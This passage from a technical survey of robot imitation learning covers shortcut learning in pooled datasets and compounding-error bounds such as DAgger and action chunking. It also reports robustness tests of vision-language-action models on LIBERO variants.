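The lamp in front of the cup is a coincidence, but other misleading cues come from the expert's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If each braking episode lasts 50 frames, a policy that brakes when the light is on matches the driver on all but the first. On the road, that policy never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the policy brakes. In the paper's example, a network with the same design drives well if the dashboard is masked out.

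Experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's reward with more demonstrations, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that reward. In Pong, the policies trained with the previous action had lower held-out loss but also lower reward.

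They also reproduce another group's results on simulated driving. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and needed an average of 2.9 human interventions, against 1.3. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of this confusion in policies that receive several past observations.

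Recordings alone generally cannot show which features cause an action and which merely accompany it. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. To choose between them, de Haan and colleagues either ask the expert what to do in selected states or run candidate policies and compare their rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead have the experimenter set the state in which an episode begins. All of these methods add information that the original recordings do not contain.

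### Shortcuts in pooled robot data

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) pools more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In simulation, three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a coke can instead. The two tasks come from different component datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute this to *shortcut learning*, a reliance on features that are irrelevant to the task but correlate with the action in the training data.

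One study passed the first image of each episode in 27 components of Open X-Embodiment through pretrained vision networks and measured how widely the results were spread. The components were far less varied than ordinary image collections. They also barely overlapped, with only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurring in more than one component.

Xing and colleagues explain with a simple model how this produces a shortcut. Let $u$ be a factor that should affect the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ one that should not, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each component, $u$ and $v$ are independent. In the pooled data they are still correlated, because the viewpoint reveals the component and the component narrows down the task. For two components of equal size that share no values of $u$ or $v$, the strength of the correlation is

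$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here $\bar{I}$ is the normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated factors and 1 if each determines the other. $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two components, measured in bits. With one viewpoint and one object per component, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$. With two equally likely viewpoints and two equally likely objects in each component, every entropy is 1 bit, so $C = 4$ and $\bar{I} = 0.5$. Variety within the components weakens the correlation but does not remove it, because the viewpoint still identifies the component with certainty.

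Overlap between components can remove the correlation between viewpoint and object, but Xing and colleagues' bound for this case is too strong as stated. It falls to zero whenever every viewpoint and every object occurs in both components, however rarely. Suppose viewpoint A and a banana each appear in 99% of one component's episodes, while viewpoint B and a watermelon each appear in 99% of the other's. The bound is zero, yet the viewpoint still predicts the object about 98% of the time in the pooled data. The proof works if the shared values are equally common in both components, so a few overlapping episodes are not enough.

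Their experiments in the LIBERO simulator are more direct. In training, they paired one range of viewpoints with one set of bowl positions and a second range with a second set, then tested the policies on the swapped pairs. The policies were a diffusion policy without language input, a small vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model pretrained on large robot datasets. At first, all three relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded on the swapped pairs, but they sometimes succeeded when the viewpoint ranges were wider or closer together. More varied bowl positions helped the two models with language input but not the diffusion policy. The experiments show the direction of the effect but not its usual size, because they used viewpoints chosen near the point where each policy's behaviour switches.

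More varied demonstrations made the policy worse when the variation was tied to the task. Raising the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success on swapped pairs of task and viewpoint to zero.

The training data for a real arm had 20 demonstrations pairing the left camera with the instruction to put a tissue bag on a plate, and 20 pairing the right camera with the instruction to do the same with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table. Xing and colleagues then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition with a fine-tuned π0. Evaluators watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera in training, 0 if it attempted the instructed task, and 0.5 for anything in between.

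| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus computer-generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

These numbers come from few trials. The improvement from 0.2 to 0.75 is too large to be noise, but the difference between the two remedies could be noise. Adding the third object helped even though the new demonstrations never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. They taught the network that the camera does not determine the task, and this carried over to the other two objects.

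Xing and colleagues also propose an explanation for which feature a network learns first. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first change to each feature's weight is proportional to how strongly that feature varies with the action. If the components' viewpoints are far apart and their instructions are close together, the viewpoint gets the larger change, like the lamp with the larger numbers in the cup example. In OXE, the images differ more between components than the instructions do. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not identify the particular shortcuts that large policies learn from OXE.

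The instruction can also end up with little influence because it barely affects the loss. *APT* (2026) considers training data in which the scene almost determines the instruction. Let $\epsilon$ be the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, measured as entropy. The lowest loss a policy can reach without the instruction is then at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest loss with it. If every scene in the data came with only one instruction, $\epsilon$ would be zero and the two losses would be equal. The paper adds that gradient descent favours the vision-only policy because it is simpler, although the bound shows only that ignoring the instruction adds little to the loss. *LangForce* (2026) analyses the same "vision shortcut" and reports gains from training by contrasting a policy that receives the instruction with one that does not.

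### Policies that replay recorded motions

A diffusion policy may fill the gaps between demonstrations by repeating one of them. He and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of a robot grasping a cup, using images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The cup was in a different position each time, spread over a table except for a square in the middle. They then tested the policy by placing the cup between the training positions, moving it slowly through the empty square, moving it out of the fixed camera's view, and adding distractions.

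To compare the robot's motion with the recordings, they defined a similarity score

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{(r)}, \tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)}, \tau^{(2)})}$$

where $\tau^{(r)}$ is the new motion, $\tau^{(1)}$ and $\tau^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest recorded motions, and $s$ is the average distance between matching points. The score is 1 for an exact repeat of a recording and 0.5 for a motion halfway between two of them. A policy that had learned how reaching depends on the cup's position should score around 0.5 for a cup halfway between two training positions.

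When the cup was between training positions, the robot closely followed one of the neighbouring recordings. The scores stayed near 1 when unfamiliar objects appeared, but a high score does not mean that the motion was useful, since a perfect repeat of the wrong reach also scores 1. Even when shown an unrelated picture, such as a cat or a dog, the robot made a motion from the training set. On unfamiliar images, the policy tended to repeat one or two particular recordings.

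He and colleagues conclude that the diffusion policy works much like a lookup table, which finds the most similar training image and returns the action stored with it. They built an explicit lookup table that used a small network to judge similarity. Like the diffusion policy, it completed all the tasks at the familiar positions, but it took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy. Equal performance does not prove that the two work the same way internally, but an experiment on training time also fits the idea. When they stopped training at the point where the error on held-out demonstrations was lowest, the policy could not accurately reproduce even the recorded motions.

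He and colleagues studied one task with few demonstrations and leave open whether the result holds for larger datasets. In small experiments with points on a curve, they found that a large network does interpolate where the training points are dense. If the policy in the cup-and-lamp example behaved like a lookup table, it could never send the arm to −0.3, because no demonstrator went there, but it could still send the arm to the lamp. The recordings would limit which motions are possible, and the policy would select one using a learned measure of similarity between images.

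A later version of the paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (ICLR 2026), reports that other designs behave differently. ACT, the method that made action chunking popular, interpolated between recorded motions but performed poorly on unfamiliar images. GR00T, a large model with extensive pretraining, also interpolated, and it performed well on unfamiliar images.

### Defaults far from the data

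A network's output on unfamiliar inputs can be wrong but still predictable. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on eight image and text datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As the inputs became more unusual, the outputs moved closer to a constant. That constant was often close to the *optimal constant solution*, the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network could not see its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a network with a squared-error loss, it is the average training target.

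In their explanation, each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant. After training, the matrices respond mostly to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. Unusual inputs lie partly outside those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the constants alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

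On unfamiliar images, a policy cloned with squared error would by default output the average recorded action. This is predictable but not necessarily safe, because the average may be an action that no demonstrator chose. For example, if some demonstrators go left around a pot and others go right, the average route runs into the pot.

Whether the default is cautious depends on the loss. In another of their tests, an image classifier could name one of ten classes, for +1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for 0. For a network trained to predict these rewards, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its training data never included abstaining as a correct answer. Behaviour cloning resembles the ordinary classifier, because demonstrators rarely record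 themselves stopping to ask for help.

Kang and colleagues did not test imitation learning, which they leave to future work, and they found exceptions to their hypothesis, such as images altered to fool a network. The diffusion policy of He and colleagues fits the hypothesis only loosely. A policy that could not see its input would do best by choosing at random among all 30 recorded motions, but theirs settled on one or two.

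*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a common type of simple network, if the network is very large, approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The output can therefore keep changing with distance instead of settling at a constant. To predict what a policy will do far from its training data, an engineer would need to know which of these behaviours applies to its network.

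### What pretraining contributes

In the cup example, the starting weights determined which policy training produced, and pretraining is a way to choose those weights. A network pretrained on millions of captioned photographs may already have similar internal features for glass and ceramic mugs, in which case a grasp learned for one would carry over to the other without further demonstrations. This is the best reason to expect sensible behaviour outside the training support, and the result for GR00T is consistent with it.

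Such similarities do not always suit the task. The π0 model that relied on the camera position in Xing and colleagues' experiment had extensive pretraining. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) compares several pretrained vision-language networks as the basis for a robot policy and finds that some are much more prone to shortcuts than others on the same dataset. Visual cues pushed the computation towards the shortcut in the early layers, and the networks differed in whether later layers corrected it to follow the instruction. Since the demonstrations were the same, they cannot explain the difference.

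Extra training targets can also influence which image features a policy relies on. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, train a policy to predict features of future images as well as actions. They obtain these features from recordings with altered visual conditions, so that the policy learns to rely on what stays the same. In their tests, the method reduced the policy's reliance on shortcuts.

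### What "arbitrary" can mean

The evidence is against Peng and colleagues' sentence if "arbitrary" means random. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested policies on instructions that identified one of two targets by its position (top or bottom) or its colour (red or blue). Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly in 100% of the cases with position words and 5% of those with colour words. Random guessing would be right half of the time, so the policy's errors on colour words were consistent, not random. The word "red" triggered a fixed movement, such as moving down, wherever the red object was.

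The demonstrations alone do not determine what a policy does on an unfamiliar image. Two engineers who use the same recordings but different pretrained networks can end up with robots that behave alike in the factory and differently in front of an unfamiliar object, such as a glass mug. Each robot's behaviour also depends on other factors, including its starting weights, loss and architecture. Someone who knew all of these factors could in principle predict the behaviour, but the recordings and the error on held-out demonstrations are not enough.

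Policies that do well in new scenes can have the same problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* warns that a model can perform well outside its training domain by accident and still fail unexpectedly later. The policy that reaches for the lamp would pass every test in which the lamp is still behind the cup, including tests with a new table, a new room or a glass cup. An evaluator would have to move the lamp to expose the error, and the demonstrations give no particular reason to try that.

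## How small errors carry a robot away from the states it was trained on

A robot can reach unfamiliar states even if nobody has changed the scene, because each wrong action changes the state from which it chooses the next one. Roboticists call the resulting growth of small errors over an episode *compounding error*.

A state shift exists before the robot moves. Compounding error begins with the robot's first action, even if the episode starts in a training scene, and Wibowo and colleagues would not count it as a shift. By step 50, either one can have left the arm in the same unfamiliar position, so an engineer has to look at how the episode began to tell them apart.

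### Deviation over fifty steps

Let $s_t$ be the robot's state at step $t$, $s_t^*$ the state the expert would have reached by then, and $\delta_t$ the distance between them. Let $f(s, \pi(s))$ be the state that follows $s$ when policy $\pi$ acts. To compare the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with the expert $\pi^*$, add and subtract the state that the learned policy would reach from the expert's position:

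$$\delta_{t+1} \le \big\|f(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t)) - f(s_t^*, \hat\pi(s_t^*))\big\| + \big\|f(s_t^*, \hat\pi(s_t^*)) - f(s_t^*, \pi^*(s_t^*))\big\|$$

The left-hand term compares the same policy acting from two nearby states. Suppose that it is never more than $a$ times the current distance, where $a$ is now a number and not an action. The right-hand term is the effect of one wrong action on the expert's own path. If that is never more than $e$, then

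$$\delta_{t+1} \le a\,\delta_t + e, \qquad \delta_t \le a^t\,\delta_0 + e\,\frac{a^t - 1}{a - 1} \quad (a \neq 1)$$

The training loss keeps $e$ small because it measures errors in the states the expert visited. It does not control $a$, which depends on what the policy does off the path. Suppose one policy undoes 10% of any sideways offset at each step, while another adds 10% to it. Neither makes a correction on the path, so both have the same loss on demonstrations that never leave it. But $a$ is 0.9 for the first policy and 1.1 for the second.

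After 50 steps, which take two seconds at 25 actions a second, the bound gives these deviations:

| Growth factor $a$ | Initial offset of 1 cm, no later errors | No initial offset, error of 0.1 cm per step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1.0 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| 1.1 | 117 cm | 116 cm | 234 cm |

These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way. Errors that pushed randomly in either direction along a line would partly cancel. The deviation from per-step errors would typically fall from 5 cm to about 0.7 cm at $a = 1$, but only from 116 cm to about 26 cm at $a = 1.1$, because the earliest errors dominate there. A real arm would hit the limits of its reach long before it was two metres off.

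### Why the extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon

An older analysis counts mistakes instead of centimetres. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow quadratically with the horizon. Let each time step cost between 0 and 1, let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an episode, and let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. Then

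$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + H^2 \epsilon$$

For a horizon of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake added only one unit of cost, the extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The square comes from a worst case in which a single mistake ruins the rest of the episode. A policy with an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could make all its mistakes at the first step, with probability 0.1. Each mistake could ruin all 100 steps, so the expected number of ruined steps would be 10. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the episode, the expected number would be 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5, which is still 50 times the 0.1 obtained by adding up the error rates.

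*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites such a case from 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. With the same error rate and sequence length, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

Whether a task behaves like this depends on how easily the expert could recover. Ross and colleagues define $c$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They prove that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ *in the states it reaches itself* has an extra cost of at most $cH\epsilon$. If the gripper drifts slightly to one side and the expert could bring it back within a few steps, $c$ might be 5, and the extra cost in the example would be at most 0.5. If the gripper drops a glass mug, no expert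 can undo it, so $c$ can be as large as the horizon, and the bound is 10 again.

### DAgger: labels for the states the robot reaches

The better bound needs a low error rate in the robot's own states, and ordinary demonstrations do not provide training data there. The DAgger algorithm (short for Dataset Aggregation) of Ross and colleagues collects it in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
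2. The trained policy controls the robot, and a computer records the states that it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action that they would have taken there. The robot does not execute these labels.
4. Engineers add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

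In the general version, the expert also controls the robot for some of the time in step 2, and this share shrinks each round. Early policies make many mistakes, so they would otherwise waste labels on states that a better policy would never visit. Still, Ross and colleagues found that the simple version, in which the expert stops steering after the first round, often did best in practice.

DAgger targets the growth factor in the recursion. When a policy drifts 1 cm to the left, the expert labels that state with a movement to the right, so a policy that adds to the offset no longer fits the data. Ross and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon $H$, one of the trained policies makes errors in the states it visits nearly as rarely as the best single policy does on all the collected data. The gap between the two error rates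 shrinks as $1/H$. If no policy of the chosen design can fit the expert's labels in all the collected states, more rounds will not help.

Labelling is difficult because the expert has to give the right motor command for an arm that the network is steering. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that access to an expert during training is costly or impossible in many applications, and ask whether such access is needed at all.

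### When a long horizon does no harm

Foster and colleagues analyse behaviour cloning with the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. This is the likelihood objective of Lazzati and colleagues. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed for a given performance need not depend on the horizon, under these conditions:

- The total reward of an episode has a fixed upper limit, however long the episode is.
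- The set of candidate policies includes the expert's.
- One policy, with the same weights, acts at every time step.

For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the expected loss of reward is then at most proportional to $R_{\max}\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R_{\max}$ is the limit on total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. A success rate meets the first condition because an episode earns 1 or 0 whatever its length. If every step can earn up to 1, the limit is the horizon $H$, and the bound grows linearly with $H$, which is still better than quadratic growth.

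It is sometimes possible to bound how often a trained policy departs from the expert without using the episode's length. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, all deterministic, and 100 demonstrations. A deterministic policy that disagrees with even one recorded action gives that action probability zero, so its log loss is infinite and training rejects it. If a candidate departs from the expert at some point in more than 10% of episodes, the probability that it agrees with all 100 demonstrations is less than 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. The probability that any of the 1,000 candidates is such a policy and survives training is therefore below 3%. So with probability above 97%, the selected policy matches the expert's every action in at least 90% of episodes.

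Foster and colleagues found that the gap between expert and imitator did not grow with episode length in experiments with a simulated two-legged walker, Walker2d, and the Atari game BeamRider. In BeamRider it shrank slightly. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, a method like DAgger cannot improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. They still think practitioners probably do see instability in cloned policies and benefits from interaction, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain these effects.

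The argument above requires a policy to match the expert's actions exactly, which is feasible for game controller buttons but not for joint angles. If the expert commands 30 degrees and the network returns 30.001, the actions do not match. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which a learner must reproduce a smooth function from $n$ noise-free samples. The learner's average error can fall in proportion to $1/n$, yet it still misses the exact value almost everywhere. For such a policy $\epsilon$ is 1, and the quadratic bound is 10,000 for an episode whose total loss can be at most 100. Rounding all angles to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible again, but it adds an error of its own, which can also compound.

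### Two systems that fit the same demonstrations

For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error can grow much faster than quadratically. Their result applies to learners that must return a smooth policy, possibly with random noise of a fixed shape added to its actions. This includes an ordinary network trained with squared error. In some tasks, such a learner can achieve a small error on the expert's states, but over $H$ steps its error in use is larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as $1.05^H$, until it reaches a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. For 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130.

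These tasks look harmless because the effect of a push dies away exponentially without any commands, and the system also settles down under the expert's control. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart, and the numbers below are one case from its family of examples. The state has a sideways position $x$ and a forward position $y$, the policy sends commands $u$ and $v$, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the positions at the next step.

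$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = 0.2y + v$$

The expert for system 1 uses $u = -1.4x - 0.6y$ and $v = 0.6x$. The expert for system 2 uses $u = 0.9x - 0.6y$ and $v = 0$. Each brings $x$ to zero in one step.

Suppose every demonstration starts with $x = 0$. Both experts then command $u = -0.6y$ and $v = 0$, so $x$ stays at zero and $y$ shrinks to a fifth at each step. The recordings from the two systems are identical. A smooth policy that copies them behaves like $u = kx - 0.6y$ near the origin, where $k$ can be any number because no recording includes a state with nonzero $x$. This table gives the factors by which a small sideways deviation then grows or shrinks at each step.

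| Learner's choice of $k$ | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (the expert for system 1) | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 (the expert for system 2) | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Deviations shrink in system 1 only if $k$ lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if it lies between −0.1 and 1.9. The ranges do not overlap, so every $k$ fails in at least one system. The best compromise still multiplies a deviation by 1.15 at each step, or by about 1,080 over 50 steps. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the expert's $-0.6y$.

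The demonstrations keep $x$ at zero, so the full construction needs a source of deviation. Half of the episodes begin in a separate region where the expert follows a complicated curve. The learner can copy that curve only approximately, so it enters the region around the origin with a slight sideways error that the expert never has.

No training method that uses only the recordings avoids this if it returns a smooth policy of the kind described. The theorem covers offline reinforcement learning, as well as methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations but cannot try actions in the real system. An engineer who knew which system the robot was in could choose a value of $k$ from the right range.

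This theorem is consistent with Foster and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on exact copying. It is also consistent with their walker experiment, which had continuous actions, because it shows that some bad systems exist, and the walker need not be one.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of their construction. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations and ran them from 80 starting states for up to 32 steps, measuring the largest deviation in the direction that the expert keeps at zero. For ordinary behaviour cloning, this deviation increased during training while the error on held-out demonstrations decreased, so using the held-out error to choose when to stop would have selected one of the worst versions. Diffusion policies deviated less, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the deviation further. Over the longer runs, random commands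 produced smaller deviations than all the learned policies because the system settles by itself. This is partly an effect of the measure, since random commands do not copy the expert. The researchers built the system to be difficult, so the experiment does not show how often real robots behave this way.

### Policies and data that escape the theorem

The theorem covers only smooth policies that act on the current state with noise of a fixed shape. Simchowitz and colleagues show how dropping any one of these restrictions can help. Their example is a one-dimensional system that multiplies $x$ by either 1.5 or −1.5 at each step and then adds the command, where the learner does not know which sign applies.

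A policy that can count time steps could command $-1.5x$ on odd steps and $1.5x$ on even steps. One of these commands cancels the motion exactly, so at worst the deviation triples once and then disappears. A policy without a clock could choose the sign according to how far $x$ is from zero, but it would be non-smooth, switching abruptly between narrow bands of distance. A third policy could toss a coin to pick the sign at each step, which gives it a 50% chance of reaching zero each time and triples the deviation otherwise. A diffusion policy can represent this kind of random choice between two opposite commands.

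These tricks have limits. Simchowitz and colleagues show that smooth policies with more general randomness still lose accuracy in the worst case, though by less. If the system is unstable without control and its state has enough dimensions, no policy of any kind learned only from the expert's ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

Even then, better recordings can solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon if the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction and the expert brings the system back after a disturbance. In the two-system example, a few demonstrations in which something had pushed the robot sideways would be enough, because they would show the expert commanding either $-1.4x$ or $0.9x$, and only one of the two systems would fit.

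### Why action chunks and disturbed demonstrations help

Both remedies are common in practice. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) provide the theory for them in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They describe stability with a formula much like the recursion above. In a stable system, the distance between two runs is at most a constant times the sum of their initial offset and the action errors, each multiplied by a factor $\rho < 1$ at every step after it occurs. The constant allows the distance to grow at first before it shrinks.

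Action chunking helps if the robot is stable without feedback. The policy's reaction to each new image can make an existing deviation larger, but the deviation fades while the policy executes a chunk without reacting. Suppose each reaction triples the deviation and each step within a chunk multiplies it by 0.9. With chunks of 8 steps, the deviation is multiplied by 3 × 0.9^8 ≈ 1.3 per chunk, so it grows. With chunks of 16 steps, the factor is about 0.56, so it shrinks. The shortest chunk that shrinks the deviation is 11 steps.

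The actual theorem has the same logic. For chunks above a minimum length, the policy's error when it runs the robot is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, regardless of the horizon. The minimum length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system and the policy. The theorem also requires that the policy would stabilise some model of the robot, though the model need not be accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not guarantee such a policy.

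Many robot arms are nearly stable without feedback from the policy. If the policy outputs target positions for the gripper, a fast low-level controller drives the arm to each target and corrects small disturbances on the way. But the controller does not correct disturbances to objects, such as a tipped mug, so assuming stability is safer when the arm moves through free space than at the moment of contact.

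In simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a difficult task called tool hang. The policies received the exact state instead of images, and the expert was a deterministic network, so neither hidden information nor an operator's reaction delay could explain the results. The robot succeeded much more often when it executed somewhat longer chunks of actions. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action did not give the same benefit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable without feedback, chunking made performance much worse.

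For unstable systems, one recommendation is to add noise to the demonstrations. A computer adds a small random disturbance to the expert's commands before the robot carries them out, but the recording keeps the commands the expert intended. The data then include the expert's corrections for small deviations. Because the disturbances enter through the motor commands, as the policy's errors later do, the data spread most widely in the directions where errors grow fastest. If half of the demonstrations are disturbed and half are clean, the policy's error when it controls the robot is at most proportional to the horizon times its error on this mixture, instead of growing exponentially with the horizon. This holds for smooth systems in which the expert recovers from disturbances, provided the noise is not too large.

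On HalfCheetah, with noise of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, recording the disturbed commands was catastrophic, while recording the intended commands improved performance. Including some clean demonstrations also matters, because using only disturbed ones can shift the average path away from the expert's usual one. The exact share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

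Adding noise performed about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, although Zhang and colleagues collected all the data in one go, without running a learned policy. Repeated rounds of labelling may therefore be unnecessary if the policy lacks only the expert's corrections near the normal path. Zhang and colleagues warn that random disturbances may be unsuitable for very delicate tasks.

### When the episode also starts in the wrong place

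These guarantees all assume that episodes during deployment start from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so they do not cover a state shift. In the recursion with fixed $a$ and $e$, the effects of an initial offset and the per-step errors add, as in the table's combined column. They multiply if the state shift also changes $a$ or $e$.

A change in appearance can disturb every action of an episode because it lasts. The glass mug is still glass at step 50, whereas an arm that starts 1 cm off has that offset only once. Suppose the unfamiliar mug raises the per-step error from 0.1 to 0.3 cm. If $a$, the factor by which each step multiplies the existing deviation, stays at 0.9, the bound on the deviation after 50 steps rises from 1 to 3 cm. If the policy also corrects itself less well around the glass mug, so that $a$ becomes 1.1, the bound rises to 349 cm. The larger error triples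 the bound, and the worse corrections multiply it by another 117.

An initial position offset can have a similar effect if the policy corrects itself only near the demonstrated path. Suppose $a$ is 0.9 within 5 cm of the path and 1.1 beyond it, with an error of 0.1 cm per step in both regions. An arm that starts 4 cm off ends up about 1 cm from the path after 50 steps. One that starts 6 cm off can be more than 50 cm away after 21 steps, which is less than a second. Tests that start the arm within 5 cm of the path would not reveal this growth in error.

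## What happens when the scene is changed in controlled tests

Because a success rate depends on the scenes in which the trials start, researchers keep the network's weights fixed, change one feature of the scene and run the trials again. They mostly do this in simulation, where two runs can be identical except for that change.

### LIBERO and its nearly repeated scenes

Most developers of vision-language-action models report results on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It has four suites of ten tasks, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, describe as follows:

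- *LIBERO-Spatial* uses the same kinds of object in different layouts.
- *LIBERO-Object* keeps the layout and the kind of task but changes the object.
- *LIBERO-Goal* sets different tasks with the same objects and layout.
- *LIBERO-Long* has a wider variety of objects, layouts and backgrounds.

The tasks within a suite differ from one another, but each is tested in nearly the same scene as in training. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the tasks and then run it on the same tasks, usually 50 times each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, background and criterion for success are the same as in training. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see. Many models succeed in more than 90% of these trials.

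The target object's starting position barely varies in LIBERO-Object, one of LIBERO's four suites. Each LIBERO task file declares a region where the target may start, and the benchmark supplies a fixed list of starting states. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared the two in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*. LIBERO-Object declares a square with 5 cm sides, but the target always starts at the same point in six of its ten tasks, and its positions span at most 1.9 cm in the other four. The other three suites do cover their declared regions.

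To test whether this matters, Allada and colleagues gave a hand-written controller only the task number. The controller looked up the object's average starting position and reached there without any image or instruction. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials on the soup task, so a success rate of 83% on this task requires neither vision nor language. When the researchers drew starting positions from the full 5 cm square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. The same controller succeeded in all 30 when given the object's true position, so the new positions were not too difficult to reach. The experiment covers one task, and the researchers do not claim that any trained network works this way.

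### Objects moved, swapped and removed

Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO in October 2025 to test models in scenes that differ from those in training. They change the objects' colour, texture or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings. They tested three vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, an open model pretrained on more than 970,000 robot episodes, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5.

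Models that had succeeded in more than 90% of the standard trials fell to 0.0% in some conditions. Success rates fell most with new positions and new tasks. With the objects moved, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of the LIBERO-Goal trials, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. When the researchers moved the target gradually, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the paper's distance units, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4.

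In example runs, researchers instructed the robot to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm still reached for the place where the dressing usually stands and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm made nearly the same motion and picked up the dressing. These examples come from one task and don't include success rates, so they don't measure how often such failures occur.

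In another example, the policy could do two familiar tasks, putting a bowl on the stove and turning on the stove, but it failed consistently when one instruction combined them.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, give success rates for a wider range of changes. They generated 14,000 variants of the LIBERO tasks, removed those that all or most models could solve, and kept 10,030. The rates are therefore lower than they would be on a random sample of the variants. There are seven kinds of change:

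- *Camera viewpoint*: they move the external camera up to twice as far away, shift it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- *Robot's starting pose*: they alter the arm's joint angles at the start of the episode.
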